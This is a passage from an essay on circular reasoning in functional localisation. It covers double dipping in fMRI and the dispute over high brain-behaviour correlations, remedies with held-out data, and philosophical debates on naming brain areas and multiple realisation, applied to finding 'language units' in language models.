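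Kriegeskorte and colleagues expect more distortion when researchers choose from more voxels. They also expect more when the chosen voxels can be scattered than when they must form a solid patch, because requiring voxels to touch limits how closely the selection can fit the noise. Both conditions apply to the localiser for language models, which selects from over a hundred thousand units and can take them from any layer. However, running a few thousand extra sentences through a model takes very little compute, whereas scanner time is expensive and people get tired. Researchers who work on models therefore have less excuse for using small samples or reusing their stimuli.

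### The argument over personality and the brain

The best-known dispute about this error concerned studies of differences between people. *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) began with correlations that looked too high. In one study of 13 people, distress at being left out of a game correlated at 0.88 with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe.

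Noise limits how strongly two measures can correlate. The observed correlation is, on average, the true correlation multiplied by √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second), where a measure's reliability is its correlation with itself on another occasion. Vul and colleagues estimated reliabilities of about 0.8 for personality questionnaires and 0.7 for fMRI. With those reliabilities, even a perfect relationship would produce an average observed correlation of only about 0.75.

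Vul and colleagues found 55 articles that reported correlations of this kind and asked the authors how they had calculated them, and 53 replied. In 28 of the articles, the researchers had computed a correlation across participants for each voxel, kept the voxels where it was highest, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. When Vul and colleagues applied this procedure to random numbers simulating 10 people and 10,000 voxels, it produced very high correlations, because with 10 people a correlation has to exceed 0.7 to pass the threshold they used.

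They also showed how the error can create an apparent difference between groups. One study reported that self-rated jealousy correlated with activity in the insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain, at 0.88 among men and −0.03 among women. The researchers had chosen the spot in the insula because the correlation there was high in men. This inflated the figure for men but not the one for women, so some difference between them was bound to appear. Claims that a component is selective risk the same error whenever a study compares the condition used to choose the component with conditions that were not used to choose it.

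Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) defended the criticised field in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*. They accepted that picking the highest correlations biases the estimates, and called this a well-known consequence of running many tests. But they argued that a whole-brain analysis is a valid, single-step way to find regions where a correlation exists. They also argued that noise alone would rarely produce large correlations in samples of typical size, and that the data collected by Vul and colleagues implied a bias of only about 0.12.

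In their *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations"* (2009), Vul and colleagues answered that the typical sample size was irrelevant. The studies they had reviewed averaged 18 people, but those that reported correlations of 0.8 averaged 12 and never had more than 16. They also argued that the gap between the average biased and unbiased correlations is not a measure of the bias, because the bias varies between studies with factors such as the true effect and the noise. They said the only reliable way to measure it is to reanalyse the data, and they knew of only one case where somebody had. In that case the correlation fell from about 0.81 to about 0.56, so the share of variation it accounted for fell from roughly 66% to 31%. The drop was twice what Lieberman and colleagues had estimated.

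The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone had relied on the size of these correlations. Lieberman and colleagues said the figures only described regions that a valid test had already found. Vul and colleagues responded by quoting a 2005 paper, co-written by Lieberman, that seems to rely on the size of a correlation as well as its location. The paper reported that activity in part of the cingulate accounted for 74% of the variation in how accurately people sensed signals from their own bodies, compared with 16% for a questionnaire, and presented this as a reason for optimism about brain measures.

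Nichols and Poline (2009), in their *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations"*, thought the argument was overstated and reducible to points that neuroimagers already knew. They may be right, but 42% of the papers surveyed by Kriegeskorte and colleagues still made the error. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that many of the correlations were grossly inflated but put most of the blame on small samples combined with strict thresholds. The table above shows how this can happen. Only extreme measurements pass a strict threshold, and in a small sample they are mostly due to chance.

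For functional localisation, the two main positions are easier to reconcile than the exchange suggests. Lieberman and colleagues are right that a properly corrected whole-brain test can show that an effect exists and roughly where it is. Vul and colleagues are right that the same test cannot reliably estimate the size of the effect in the voxels it selected. The test is therefore enough for a researcher who only wants to find the face area, but measuring how selective that area is requires another measurement.

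### Testing on fresh data

The simplest remedy is to choose components with one set of data and measure them with another. Both sets can come from the same people, but their noise must be independent. In fMRI, noise carries over from one moment to the next, so if a researcher assigns alternate images to the two sets, the same stray fluctuation will appear in both. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend dividing the data by whole scanning runs, with odd-numbered runs in one set and even-numbered runs in the other.

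For a language model, the counterpart of a stray fluctuation is a quirk of the stimuli. If the test sentences reuse the templates or most of the vocabulary of the sentences used to choose the units, the quirks will recur and the test will be too easy. How demanding AlKhamissi and colleagues' test was therefore depends on how much their new sentences differed from the old ones.

A researcher can also select on held-out data without noticing. Suppose somebody tries five localisers, measures each on the same held-out sentences, and reports the one that scored best. Its score is biased upwards because the same sentences were used to choose the localiser and to evaluate it. The same problem arises with ablation. If a researcher switches off the top 0.5%, 1% and 2% of units and reports whichever cutoff did the most damage to performance on a language test, the reported damage is partly luck, even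 though it is a causal measurement and independent of how the units were ranked.

Splitting the data leaves less for choosing components and less for testing them. Cross-validation recovers some of what is lost. The researcher divides the data into, for example, five parts, chooses components with four of them, measures the effect in the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used as the test. The researcher has to choose the components afresh each time. Choosing them once with all the data and cross-validating only the later steps repeats the error in the first demonstration by Kriegeskorte and colleagues, which produced 90% accuracy on random numbers.

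Each round may choose slightly different components, so the average result measures how well the selection procedure works rather than how well any one set of components performs. This matters if the researcher later wants to study a particular set.

How far a held-out result generalises also depends on how the held-out data differ from the data used to choose the components. Vul and colleagues had recommended cross-validating across scanning runs, but in their reply they allowed that cross-validating across people might be necessary, because a correlation that holds in new scans of the same 12 people may not hold in other people. Likewise, units that respond selectively to new sentences of the same kind may not do so for sentences from legal contracts or poems.

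### Choosing by one contrast and testing by another

Friston and Henson preferred a factorial design, which varies two factors in every combination, to a separate localiser. For example, a researcher could show people faces and objects, both upright and upside down. Comparing faces with objects would locate the region, and comparing upright with upside-down pictures would test it in the same scans.

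Choosing and testing voxels on the same data can work because the sum and difference of two numbers can be independent. Suppose a voxel's average response is A in one condition and B in another. A researcher selects voxels that respond strongly overall, with a high A + B, and then tests whether A − B differs from zero. Noise that raises A raises both the sum and the difference, while noise that raises B raises the sum but lowers the difference. If A and B are equally noisy, these effects cancel and the selection does not bias the test towards either condition.

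The covariance of A + B with A − B is the variance of A minus the variance of B. If observations have independent noise with the same variance σ² in both conditions, this equals σ²(1/n_A − 1/n_B), where n_A and n_B are the numbers of observations. It is zero when n_A = n_B.

When the numbers of observations are unequal, the selection introduces a bias. With 30 observations of A and 10 of B, the average for B is noisier, so voxels with a high sum tend to be those where noise raised the average for B. If a researcher keeps the top 1% of voxels by their sum and none has any true response, the chosen voxels will appear to prefer B by about half a standard deviation. The same bias arises with equal numbers of observations if responses in one condition are more variable. Such a difference in variability seems quite likely between sentences and non-words in a language model, and the researcher can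 check for it directly.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues give a general test for designs with more conditions. It requires that c₁ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹c₂ = 0, where X is the table recording which condition was present at each time point, and c₁ and c₂ are the lists of contrast weights used for choosing and testing. Orthogonal weights (c₁ᵀc₂ = 0) are not enough. A full version of the test also accounts for noise that carries over from one time point to the next.

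Kriegeskorte and colleagues confirmed this with 200,000 simulated voxels of pure noise, keeping the top 1% by A + B. The chosen voxels showed no average preference for A or B when the design was balanced and the noise was independent, but they did when the design was unbalanced or noise carried over strongly between time points. The researchers suspect that the bias from carried-over noise is small in fMRI experiments that present stimuli in blocks, but they advise checking for it.

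Saxe and colleagues had objected that factorial designs would use the same data to find a region and to measure the effect that defined it. Friston and Henson called this "a remarkable statement", arguing that nobody would test the same effect they had used to find the region. They added that combining the localiser and the main experiment in one analysis uses the data more efficiently than keeping them separate. Kriegeskorte and colleagues agree that it is best to use all the data for both finding the region and testing it when researchers have shown that the contrasts used for each are independent.

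Friston and Henson were largely right about the mathematics, but the remedy covers fewer questions than it first appears to. A researcher who finds a region by comparing faces with objects can't use the same scans to measure how much more it responds to faces than to objects, or to compare faces with houses, since that comparison also includes the response to faces. A response profile is made up of these figures, so a study of what a region responds to will usually need separate data. A smaller problem is that Friston and Henson describe the effects as independent "up to second order statistics", which amounts to full independence only if the noise is normally distributed. If a few units in a language model sometimes take extreme values, selecting by overall response will favour those units, and their differences between conditions will vary more than a standard test assumes.

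### Correcting for the selection

A researcher with only one dataset can try to correct for the selection mathematically. Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2009) thought this was possible in principle but wrote that the methods still had to be developed. Statisticians have since done much of that work under the name of selective inference, which Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) list in *High-Dimensional Statistics* among the prominent modern tools for measuring uncertainty.

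A test can correct for selection by comparing a result only with others that would also have been selected. For example, a unit might be chosen because its t-statistic exceeded 2.33, and have a t of 2.67. Noise alone produces a t above 2.33 about 1% of the time and a t of 2.67 or more about 0.38% of the time, so about 38% of the noise-only units that pass the selection reach 2.67. The result is therefore unremarkable for a selected unit, although 0.38% on its own looks like strong evidence. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the unit would need a t of about 3.29, and a researcher who tests all 1,300 chosen units would need a higher threshold still.

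The correction depends on an accurate description of how the selection worked. It needs an explicit selection rule and a reasonable model of the noise, including how the noise in one unit relates to that in others. A rule such as "keep the top 1%" is easy to write down, but researchers often also look at the results, drop a contrast that seemed not to work, and try another, and no formula can account for steps that nobody recorded. For units that only just passed the cutoff, the corrected estimates can be so uncertain that they are of little use. Where new data are easy to collect, as they are for language models, collecting them is usually simpler and more convincing than correcting the original estimates.

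Another easy safeguard is to run the entire analysis on data that contain no effect. For a language model, the researcher could randomly shuffle the labels "sentence" and "non-word", rank the units again and measure the apparent selectivity of the top 1%. If selectivity is not much higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, most of it comes from the selection. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also recommend tests on random data, but warn that passing one does not prove an analysis sound.

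### A response that replicates under the wrong name

All of these remedies deal with noise. If a unit prefers sentences to non-words in ten separate sets of stimuli, the preference is real, but this doesn't show which feature of the sentences the unit responds to. Suppose it responds to common pieces of words. Ordinary sentences contain more of these than invented words do, so the localiser will select the unit every time. The researcher might call it a language unit and find that its selectivity replicates on fresh data, although it would respond just as strongly to a shopping list or to common words in random order. Testing it on more sentences and non-words would make the researcher more confident in the wrong label.

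Changing the contrast would reveal the mistake. Scrambled sentences made of common words would distinguish the two explanations, because a unit that tracks common words should respond about as strongly to the scrambled sentences as to normal ones.

Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, describes a related fault in brain network research. Many studies present a feature as new without testing it against existing knowledge, and some of them report what was already known as a discovery. Rubinov estimates that this affected more than 3,000 studies over about a decade. His remedy is to build the known facts into a benchmark model and test whether the new claim explains anything beyond it. For the language units, a benchmark might predict each unit's response from word frequency and text length. If it predicts the preference for sentences just as well on new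 stimuli, the researcher does not yet have a reason to explain that preference in terms of language.

Fresh data also can't correct for results that a researcher leaves out. Kriegeskorte and colleagues compare double dipping to retouching photographs, and selective reporting to taking accurate photographs and publishing only some of them. A researcher might test a chosen set of units on arithmetic, music notation and computer code, all with new stimuli, and report only the two tests in which the units showed little activity. Both results would be correct, but readers would still think the units more specific to language than they are.

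## Whether the claimed function is true by definition

Fresh data can show that a response was not luck, but no data can test a claim that follows from the meaning of a name. Friston and Henson seem to have had this in mind when they called research on functional regions of interest a tautology. They did not set the argument out in steps, but for the face area it would go like this:

1. "The face area" means whatever tissue responds more to faces than to objects.
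2. So "the face area responds more to faces than to objects" follows from the meaning of the words.
3. A sentence that follows from the meaning of its words reports no discovery about the brain and explains nothing about it.
4. So "the face area responds more to faces than to objects" is neither a discovery nor an explanation.

The third step is hard to dispute, since we don't need a survey to learn that bachelors are unmarried. But the conclusion applies to only one sentence, and it is a problem for the method only if researchers have little else to report about the region, or if the first step is right about what the name means.

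### What the definition leaves open

A definition does not guarantee that anything fits it. Suppose a researcher numbers a set of photographs at random and defines the "even area" as the tissue that responds more to the even-numbered ones. "The even area prefers even-numbered photographs" is true by definition, like the sentence about the face area, but with a strict threshold almost nobody would have an even area. Kanwisher and colleagues found a face area in 12 of 15 people, which they could not have worked out from the definition.

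The definition also doesn't imply that the tissue forms a patch. Suppose 100 of 20,000 voxels pass the face test. If they were scattered at random, each would have on average about 0.13 passing voxels among its 26 immediate neighbours, compared with about 16 if they formed a solid block of five by five by four. Some clumping would appear even in noise, because blood vessels and the smoothing of scans make neighbouring voxels resemble each other. But noise would not put the clump on the same fold in one person after another, and the definition doesn't imply that the clump will be there.

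The region's other properties are contingent too, such as its weaker response to houses and its sensitivity to whole faces rather than separate parts. Someone who knew only how researchers chose the region could not confidently predict these properties.

The objection is stronger against language models, because a rule that selects the top 1% of units will always select some, and those units need not form a patch. Researchers then have to rely almost entirely on the units' other properties and on whether similar results appear in other models.

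The trivial claim that the face area responds more to faces can be read in two ways. If "responds more" refers to the measured response in one scan, the claim is guaranteed to be true but describes only that scan. If it refers to the tissue's true response, a voxel that passed the test because of noise was never part of the face area. The scan is then only evidence that the tissue meets the definition, and that evidence can be misleading.

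### Dormitive virtue

According to the third step, a definitional claim also explains nothing. The usual comparison is with a scene in Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), in which examiners ask a candidate doctor why opium puts people to sleep. He answers that it has a dormitive virtue, meaning a power to cause sleep, and they applaud him.

"People recognise faces because they have a face area" can be just as empty. If "face area" only means tissue that responds to faces, the sentence doesn't explain how people recognise someone familiar from an image on the retina.

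The candidate's answer does have a little content, because it attributes sleep to the opium rather than to the warm bed or the patient's expectations. Similarly, a neurologist who says that a patient stopped recognising faces because a stroke destroyed the face area could be wrong. The cause might be the patient's eyes, or the tissue might respond to faces without contributing to recognition. The neurologist has usefully said which damage caused the problem, but not what the tissue did before the stroke.

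Later research on opium shows how a researcher can get beyond this stage. In the early nineteenth century the German pharmacist Friedrich Sertürner separated opium into its constituents and tried them on dogs to find the one that caused sleep. He called it *principium somniferum*, the sleep-causing principle, and later renamed it after Morpheus, the Greek god of dreams. Like "dormitive virtue", the first name described the substance only by its effect. But the substance formed crystals and behaved chemically as an alkali, so other chemists could identify it without testing whether it caused sleep. An experiment could then contradict the claim that morphine causes sleep. Chemists could also study the substance's structure, and pharmacologists eventually found the brain receptors on which it acts.

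Sertürner identified a component by its function, much as researchers do with a localiser. This was not a problem, because he could then recognise the component by other means. A brain region may likewise be recognisable by its anatomy and connectivity.

### Fixing what a name refers to

The first step of the objection is to assume that the localiser gives the meaning of "face area". In his 1970 lectures, later published as *Naming and Necessity*, the philosopher Saul Kripke distinguished giving the meaning of a name from fixing what it refers to. One of his examples is the metre. Suppose somebody introduces "one metre" as the length of a certain stick in Paris at a certain moment. They know without measuring that the stick is one metre long at that moment. But the stick could have been hotter then and therefore longer, in which case it would not have been one metre long. The description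 picked out a length, and the name stands for that length even in imagined situations where the description doesn't fit it.

A description can also match nothing. In the 1840s the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that another planet was disturbing it, and observers found Neptune close to where he said it would be. He later proposed another planet, which astronomers called Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan does not exist.

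If the face test only fixes the reference of "face area", the name stands for a piece of tissue that could have developed differently. It might lose its preference for faces after an injury and still be the same piece of tissue. Researchers could even discover that its main function is something else.

In *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions* (2010), the philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that a hypothesis linking a structure to a function fixes the reference of a brain area's name, such as "visual cortex", without giving its meaning. It is therefore not a conceptual truth that visual cortex is for vision, and one can say without contradiction that it processes sound.

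According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, researchers rerouted nerve fibres in ferret embryos so that signals from the eyes went to the auditory cortex. The animals could see to some extent, though less well than normal ferrets. This result would be hard to state if "auditory cortex" meant "cortex that processes sound", because the cortex in question was processing signals from the eyes.

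Researchers also still use the name "Broca's area" for roughly the same part of the brain, even though they no longer accept the hypothesis behind it. Figdor notes that they now attribute speech production to a more widely distributed set of areas. Some patients with damage to Broca's area do not have the speech disorder called Broca's aphasia, and some patients with the disorder have no damage there. Figdor concedes that after enough revision it may be unclear whether a name still refers to the same thing or now refers to something new.

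Kripke's distinction answers only part of the objection. It shows that a region can be more than its response to the localiser, so researchers can be wrong about the region and learn new things about it. But the fact used to fix the reference is still not evidence. A researcher who picked out tissue by its preference for faces learns nothing by citing that preference again, just as whoever set the standard for the metre learns nothing by announcing that the stick is a metre long. The objection is correct on this point under any theory of names.

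### A face patch in the wrong place

Suppose a person's only face-selective patch is in the frontal lobe. Researchers' definition of the fusiform face area determines whether this person has one. It also determines which findings about the area could have turned out differently.

| Claim about the face area | Rule 1: any tissue that passes the test today | Rule 2: tissue in the fusiform gyrus that passes the test today | Rule 3: the tissue that passed in this person's first scan |
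|---|---|---|---|
| It passes the face test today | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Open |
| It lies in the fusiform gyrus | Open | Guaranteed | Open |
| Everyone has one | Open | Open | Open |
| It responds weakly to houses | Open | Open | Open |

("Guaranteed" here means guaranteed if the person has such an area at all.)

Under the second rule, which is close to normal practice, the person with the frontal patch has no fusiform face area. This is a reasonable way to use the term, but a researcher who follows the rule cannot present the location as a finding, because no patch elsewhere could have counted against it. The researcher can still report how many people have such a patch in the fusiform gyrus, since that number could have been different. Kanwisher and colleagues could report this because they kept the three people without a significant area in the count. If they had excluded those three,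 "all participants had a face area" would have been true of any group.

Under the first rule the frontal patch is a face area, but the rule doesn't show that it is the same kind of thing as other people's face areas. On Kripke's account of words like "gold", people fixed the word's reference by pointing to samples, and something else counts as gold only if it has the same underlying nature, so iron pyrite isn't gold even though it looks like it. For gold, that nature is its atomic number, but neuroscientists have no single agreed property that makes two patches of cortex the same kind of thing. They could check whether the frontal patch represents whole faces, whether it has similar connections and what happens when a surgeon stimulates it. If the results were mixed, there might be no further fact about whether it was "really" the face area, and it would be sensible to just report the results.

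### A model that changes its units

Suppose a researcher finds the 1,300 language units in a model the size of Llama 3 8B, then trains the model further on computer code and runs the localiser again, and this time it selects a somewhat different set of 1,300 units.

If "the language network" means whatever units are in the top 1% now, the network would still exist whatever the extra training had done, even if the model now produced only gibberish. If the name refers to the original units, the researcher can ask whether those units still prefer sentences and whether removing them still harms the model's language. The answer to each question could be yes or no, so the second definition is more useful for studying what training did.

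Overlap between the two sets is also informative, but only when compared with a baseline. Two random selections of 1,300 units from 131,072 would share about 13. An overlap of 900 would be far above chance, but it could still be a sign of change if selections made with two different sets of sentences shared 1,250 units in the original model. Very small changes can make units near the cutoff enter or leave the selection, so the researcher should also compare the units' responses.

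Tracking units by their position works here because the second model developed from the first. But a position is only a label, since swapping positions 7 and 8 throughout a model and rearranging its weights to match would not change the text it produces.

### From brain maps to the nature of mental states

Philosophers of mind face a related problem on a larger scale. Many hold that mental states are multiply realised, meaning that the same mental state has different physical bases in different creatures. Hilary Putnam argued in 1967 that mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain, although their nervous systems differ greatly. If so, pain cannot be identical with any one kind of brain state. Some philosophers concluded that neuroscience has little to offer psychology, since creatures with very different brains could have the same psychology.

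Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, reply that neuroscientists' own methods count against multiple realisation. Bechtel and Mundale's longer paper of 1999 has the same main title and became the usual target for critics. In outline, the argument is:

1. If mental states were multiply realised, neuroscientists would have to map the brain without relying on psychological function and without comparing species.
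2. They do rely on psychological function, and they do compare species.
3. Their maps have been fruitful, for example in predicting the effects of damage and in dividing vision into separate processes.
4. So it is unlikely that mental states are multiply realised, at least among living organisms on Earth.

A good deal of history supports the second premise. Bechtel and Mundale point out that Korbinian Brodmann, whose 1909 map showed 47 areas in the human brain, drew on 55 species and gave matching areas the same number. He distinguished areas by their cells and layers, but his ultimate goal was a theory of function. In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David van Essen distinguished 32 visual areas in the macaque, a monkey that researchers often use to study human vision. They could identify only a minority of these areas by cell structure, about half by an orderly map of the visual field, and nearly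 all by patterns of connection.

If a brain area is identified by its function, the claim that it performs that function might be true by definition rather than supported by evidence. Suppose neuroscientists gave a human area and a macaque area the same name only because both process motion. The claim that the same area processes motion in both species would then follow from the naming rule, so it could not count against multiple realisation.

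The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa came close to making this charge in the comments on his blog post *Brain lesions and multiple realization*. A reader had defended Bechtel and Mundale by saying that neuroscientists individuate areas partly by what they do and how they do it. Aizawa answered with an imaginary dialogue in which Bechtel and Mundale tell him that a function is realised in only one way, by a certain area. He asks what that area is, and they reply that neuroscientists define it as the area that performs the function. Aizawa does not use the word "circular", and he offers the dialogue as a version of the reader's proposal, not a summary of the published argument.

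The worry is stronger the more a component's name depends on its function. For example, researchers matched the visual areas V3 and V3A between macaques and humans by their maps of the visual field. Figdor reports that in macaques V3 is moderately sensitive to motion and V3A is not, while in humans it is the other way round. The difference was so striking that an anonymous reviewer suggested swapping the two names in humans to match motion sensitivity, but the researchers kept the names as they were.

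If they had accepted the suggestion, motion sensitivity would have belonged to "V3" in both species. The shared name would have hidden a difference between the species, because the two areas called V3 would still have had different maps of the visual field.

The case also shows that calling an area the same in two species is a substantive claim when it rests on several criteria. A map of the visual field shows which part of the scene an area's cells respond to, but not what they compute about it. It is therefore a finding when areas with the same map and similar connections turn out to perform the same function in two species, and V3 shows that they do not always do so.

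Bechtel and Mundale therefore seem to face a dilemma. Their second premise needs neuroscientists to rely on psychological function when deciding which brain areas are the same, but the more they rely on it, the less a match in function proves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aizawa challenged the second premise in 2009 by re-examining Bechtel and Mundale's own examples from vision. He argued that claims about psychological function don't play the role in brain mapping that Bechtel and Mundale say they do. He also rejected the first premise, because multiple realisation doesn't rule out comparing brains or using psychological function to map them.

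### One location, many arrangements

Aizawa's blog post was mainly about a different gap in the argument. Bechtel and Mundale say that researchers who study brain damage implicitly reject multiple realisation among humans, because they assume that damage to a given area will cause the same deficit in anyone. Aizawa accepts for the sake of argument that a function always occurs in the same area, but denies that it must therefore have the same physical basis every time. A car's tailpipe is always at the far end of the exhaust system, but manufacturers build tailpipes in many ways. Similarly, cells in the primary visual cortex, or V1, might be organised differently in different people and still do the same job.

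Aizawa (2007), in *Brain lesions and multiple realization (Round 2)*, breaks the inference into smaller steps. It starts from the claim that researchers assume damage to an area always causes the same deficit. It then infers that they assume the function is always realised in that area, and from this that they assume it is realised in only one way. The last step is faulty. The conclusion is also only about what researchers assume, which may be false. To reach a conclusion about brains, Bechtel and Mundale need something like the rule that whatever neuroscientists assume is true. Aizawa would rather look directly at the researchers' evidence.

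Readers of the two posts defended Bechtel and Mundale in several ways. One pointed out that neuroscientists distinguish V1 from its neighbours partly by how its cells are organised, so any two areas that count as V1 already have some structure in common. This is true, but it only limits how much their structure can vary, because two pieces of cortex can have the same layers and cell types and still differ in their detailed wiring.

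Another reader objected that nobody had made the deduction Aizawa was attacking, and suggested that a single physical basis may be the best explanation of why researchers generalise from one brain to another. Aizawa agreed that this was possible but asked for a reason to think so, and evidence from lesions cannot provide one. A stroke that destroys V1 would cause the same deficit whether V1 was wired the same way in everyone or differently in each person. A third reader suggested that scientists first find out where a function occurs and only later how the tissue performs it. On this view, researchers at the first stage have not rejected multiple realisation, because they have not yet asked about it.

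### Figdor's reply from neuroscience

Figdor disputes the claim about researchers' assumptions more directly, by pointing to neuroscientists who have proposed a form of multiple realisation. They call it degeneracy, a biological term for the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. In the brain, this means that more than one structure can support a given mental function, in different people or in the same person.

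Cathy Price and Karl Friston reported evidence of this in 2002. They had scanned healthy people during tasks that involve meaning, such as naming pictures, and patients with brain damage who still performed such tasks at normal levels. The damage lay in areas that were active in the healthy people, and the patients showed activity in entirely different areas. Price and Friston concluded that none of the areas active in the healthy people was necessary for the tasks.

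This is good evidence that at least some neuroscientists do not assume a single physical basis. It is less clear whether this is a case of multiple realisation. The patients might have used a different strategy, in which case different tissue did a different job that led to the same answer. Figdor recognises this difficulty and describes a cautious policy that counts a case as multiple realisation only if different structures support the same strategy, or the same step in it. Normal scores on a naming test are not enough to show that they do.

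Figdor also finds an ambiguity in Bechtel and Mundale's first premise, that multiple realisation would force neuroscientists to map brain areas without relying on function. "Brain area" can mean an anatomical area, which researchers mark out by features such as cell types and connections. They already do this without using a region's role in cognition as a criterion, even if they ultimately hope to learn about cognition. "Brain area" can also mean what Figdor calls a cognitive area, which combines an anatomical location with a function. Mapping cognitive areas does involve function, but degeneracy is no reason to stop mapping them.

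The same distinction shows how to avoid claims about a localised region that are true by definition. Figdor observes that researchers assign the early stages of vision to the cortex along a particular groove at the back of the brain, not to V1. "V1" is the name for that pairing of place and function. "V1 performs early vision" may therefore sound trivial, but "the cortex along this groove performs early vision" is plainly something researchers had to find out. Researchers studying a language model can likewise replace "the language network" with a list of layers and positions.

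### How finely to divide minds and brains

Bechtel and Mundale's second argument depends less on how neuroscientists name brain areas. They suspect that multiple realisation looks plausible because philosophers divide mental states coarsely and brain states finely. Putnam could attribute hunger to both a human and an octopus because he ignored the differences in what they eat and how they look for food. If he had ignored as many differences between their brains, he might have counted them as being in the same brain state too. Dividing mental states and brain states equally finely should restore a one-to-one match between them.

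This is a fair criticism of many philosophical examples, but it can make a one-to-one match true by definition. Bechtel and Mundale add that when different brain activity seems to go with the same mental state, researchers have usually not divided the mental states finely enough. If a researcher may always respond to a mismatch by dividing further, no observation will count as multiple realisation. For the argument to have empirical content, the researcher needs to settle what counts as the same mental state before looking at the brain, for example by behaviour on an agreed set of tests. Figdor notes that both multiple realisation and its denial become trivial if anyone may match mental functions and brain structures at whatever level of abstraction they like.

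The choice of examples can also favour one answer. Human and macaque visual areas are often homologous, meaning that both species inherited them from a common ancestor, so we would expect them to be similar. *Testing Multiple Readability*, a reply to Bechtel and Mundale, argues that the relevant evidence is therefore not homologous traits but homoplasies, similar traits that evolved independently, like the wings of birds and bats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro raised a similar objection in 2008, although he is sceptical of multiple realisation. He recommended looking for different brains with similar visual abilities. A common physical basis in such brains would be much stronger evidence against multiple realisation, because neither shared ancestry nor a shared name would have given us reason to expect it.

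## Whether localisation assumes the functions it reports

A finding can hold up on fresh data, and not be true merely by definition, and still depend on something the researcher assumed before the scan. Researchers who attribute a mental operation to a region have usually assumed that the operation is a separate part of the mind and that the two tasks they compared differ only in that operation. This is circularity by presupposition, and critics of brain imaging have objected to it mainly in subtraction, the comparison that every localiser uses.

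### Subtracting one task from another

The method predates brain scanners. Alexander, Trengove and van Leeuwen (2015), in *Donders is dead*, credit the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders (1818–1889) with first applying it to the mind. He compared how long people took to make a simple response with how long they took when they also had to make a choice. If the simple response took 200 milliseconds and the response with a choice took 280, he would attribute the extra 80 to choosing.

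Cognitive subtraction applies the same reasoning to brain activity. A researcher designs two tasks that should differ in one mental operation, scans people doing both, and credits the difference in activity to that operation. Petersen, Fox and colleagues, in *Positron emission tomographic studies of the processing of single words*, used a ladder of four tasks. They measured blood flow with positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks a radioactive tracer, while people did the following:

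1. They looked at a fixation point.
2. They looked at or listened to words.
3. They said each word aloud.
4. They said a verb to go with each word, such as "eat" for "cake".

Each task contains the one before it and adds something. When brain activity during the first task was subtracted from activity during the second, visual or auditory areas remained. Subtracting the second from the third left mostly areas that control movement, and subtracting the third from the fourth left an area in the left prefrontal cortex. Petersen and colleagues described tasks like the fourth as making "semantic or attentional demands", which is more cautious than concluding that the prefrontal area deals with the meanings of words.

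Even that conclusion requires people to see the word "cake" and speak in the same way when they answer "eat" as when they read the word aloud. Friston and Price, in *Modules and brain mapping*, call this the assumption of pure insertion, which is that a researcher can add an operation without changing the existing ones or prompting new ones. It could fail because people might look harder at a word when they have to think of a verb for it, which would increase activity in visual areas. Somebody who reads "cake" aloud probably also understands it, so the subtraction would remove some of the activity it was supposed to isolate.

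Friston, Price and colleagues (1996), in *The Trouble with Cognitive Subtraction*, tested the assumption with object recognition and the retrieval of an object's name. Part of the inferotemporal cortex responded when people recognised objects, and this response changed greatly when they also retrieved the name. Retrieving a name did not activate the region by itself. These made-up responses show the pattern:

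| | No name retrieved | Name retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| No object recognised | 10 | 10 |
| Object recognised | 12 | 17 |

A researcher who ran only the two tasks in the bottom row would find a difference of 17 − 12 = 5 and attribute it to name retrieval. One who ran only the top row would find a difference of 10 − 10 = 0 and conclude that the region is not involved in retrieving names. Under pure insertion the two differences would be equal. The gap between them, 5 − 0 = 5, is an interaction, and measuring it requires all four tasks. Friston and colleagues concluded that the region plays a part in retrieving names, but only while people are naming objects.

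Friston and Price later wrote that their "first misconception" was thinking they could associate the activity with the added process. By then, their laboratory had not used a single-factor design in nearly ten years. But subtraction is still the usual introduction to the subject. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a November 2025 primer on a method that measures brain activity with light, calls it a useful starting point and presents interaction designs as a way to go further.

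A failure of pure insertion matters little if a researcher uses a localised region only as a landmark. The assumption matters when the researcher claims that the region performs a particular operation, and the language localiser's two conditions clearly differ in more than one operation.

### Van Orden and Paap's argument

Van Orden and Paap (1997), in *Functional Neuroimages Fail to Discover Pieces of Mind*, went well beyond doubts about pure insertion and called the whole logic of subtraction circular. Set out in steps, the argument is:

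1. A difference between two scans can reveal a component of the mind only if the mind already consists of separate components that pass information strictly forwards, without feedback.
2. A researcher can be sure of choosing two tasks that differ in one component only with a true theory of the components that each task uses.
3. So the researcher has to know the components before scanning in order to discover them by scanning.
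4. The mind is unlikely to be built in this way, and researchers are unlikely to have such a theory.
5. This is why the approach has failed to produce general and reliable accounts of the mind's components.

The philosopher Alva Noë illustrated the point about feedback in a column carried by the radio station WVAS (2012). A researcher who wants to isolate the judgement that two words rhyme might subtract the brain activity for perceiving the words. But people hear expected sounds more easily than unexpected ones, so someone listening for a rhyme may perceive the words differently. Whether the task divides into perceiving and then judging is an empirical question, and Noë objects to assuming the answer.

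The first step is stricter than it needs to be, because subtraction requires only that the other operations contribute equally to both scans, and feedback that is the same in both will cancel out. Feedback makes equal contributions less likely, as the rhyming example shows, but whether it distorts a comparison depends on the tasks. The second step relies on the demand for certainty about the starting theory. Few sciences begin with a theory they know to be true, and a researcher can reasonably begin with one that may be false if the results could expose the mistake. The dispute is therefore about whether the results could show that the theory is false.

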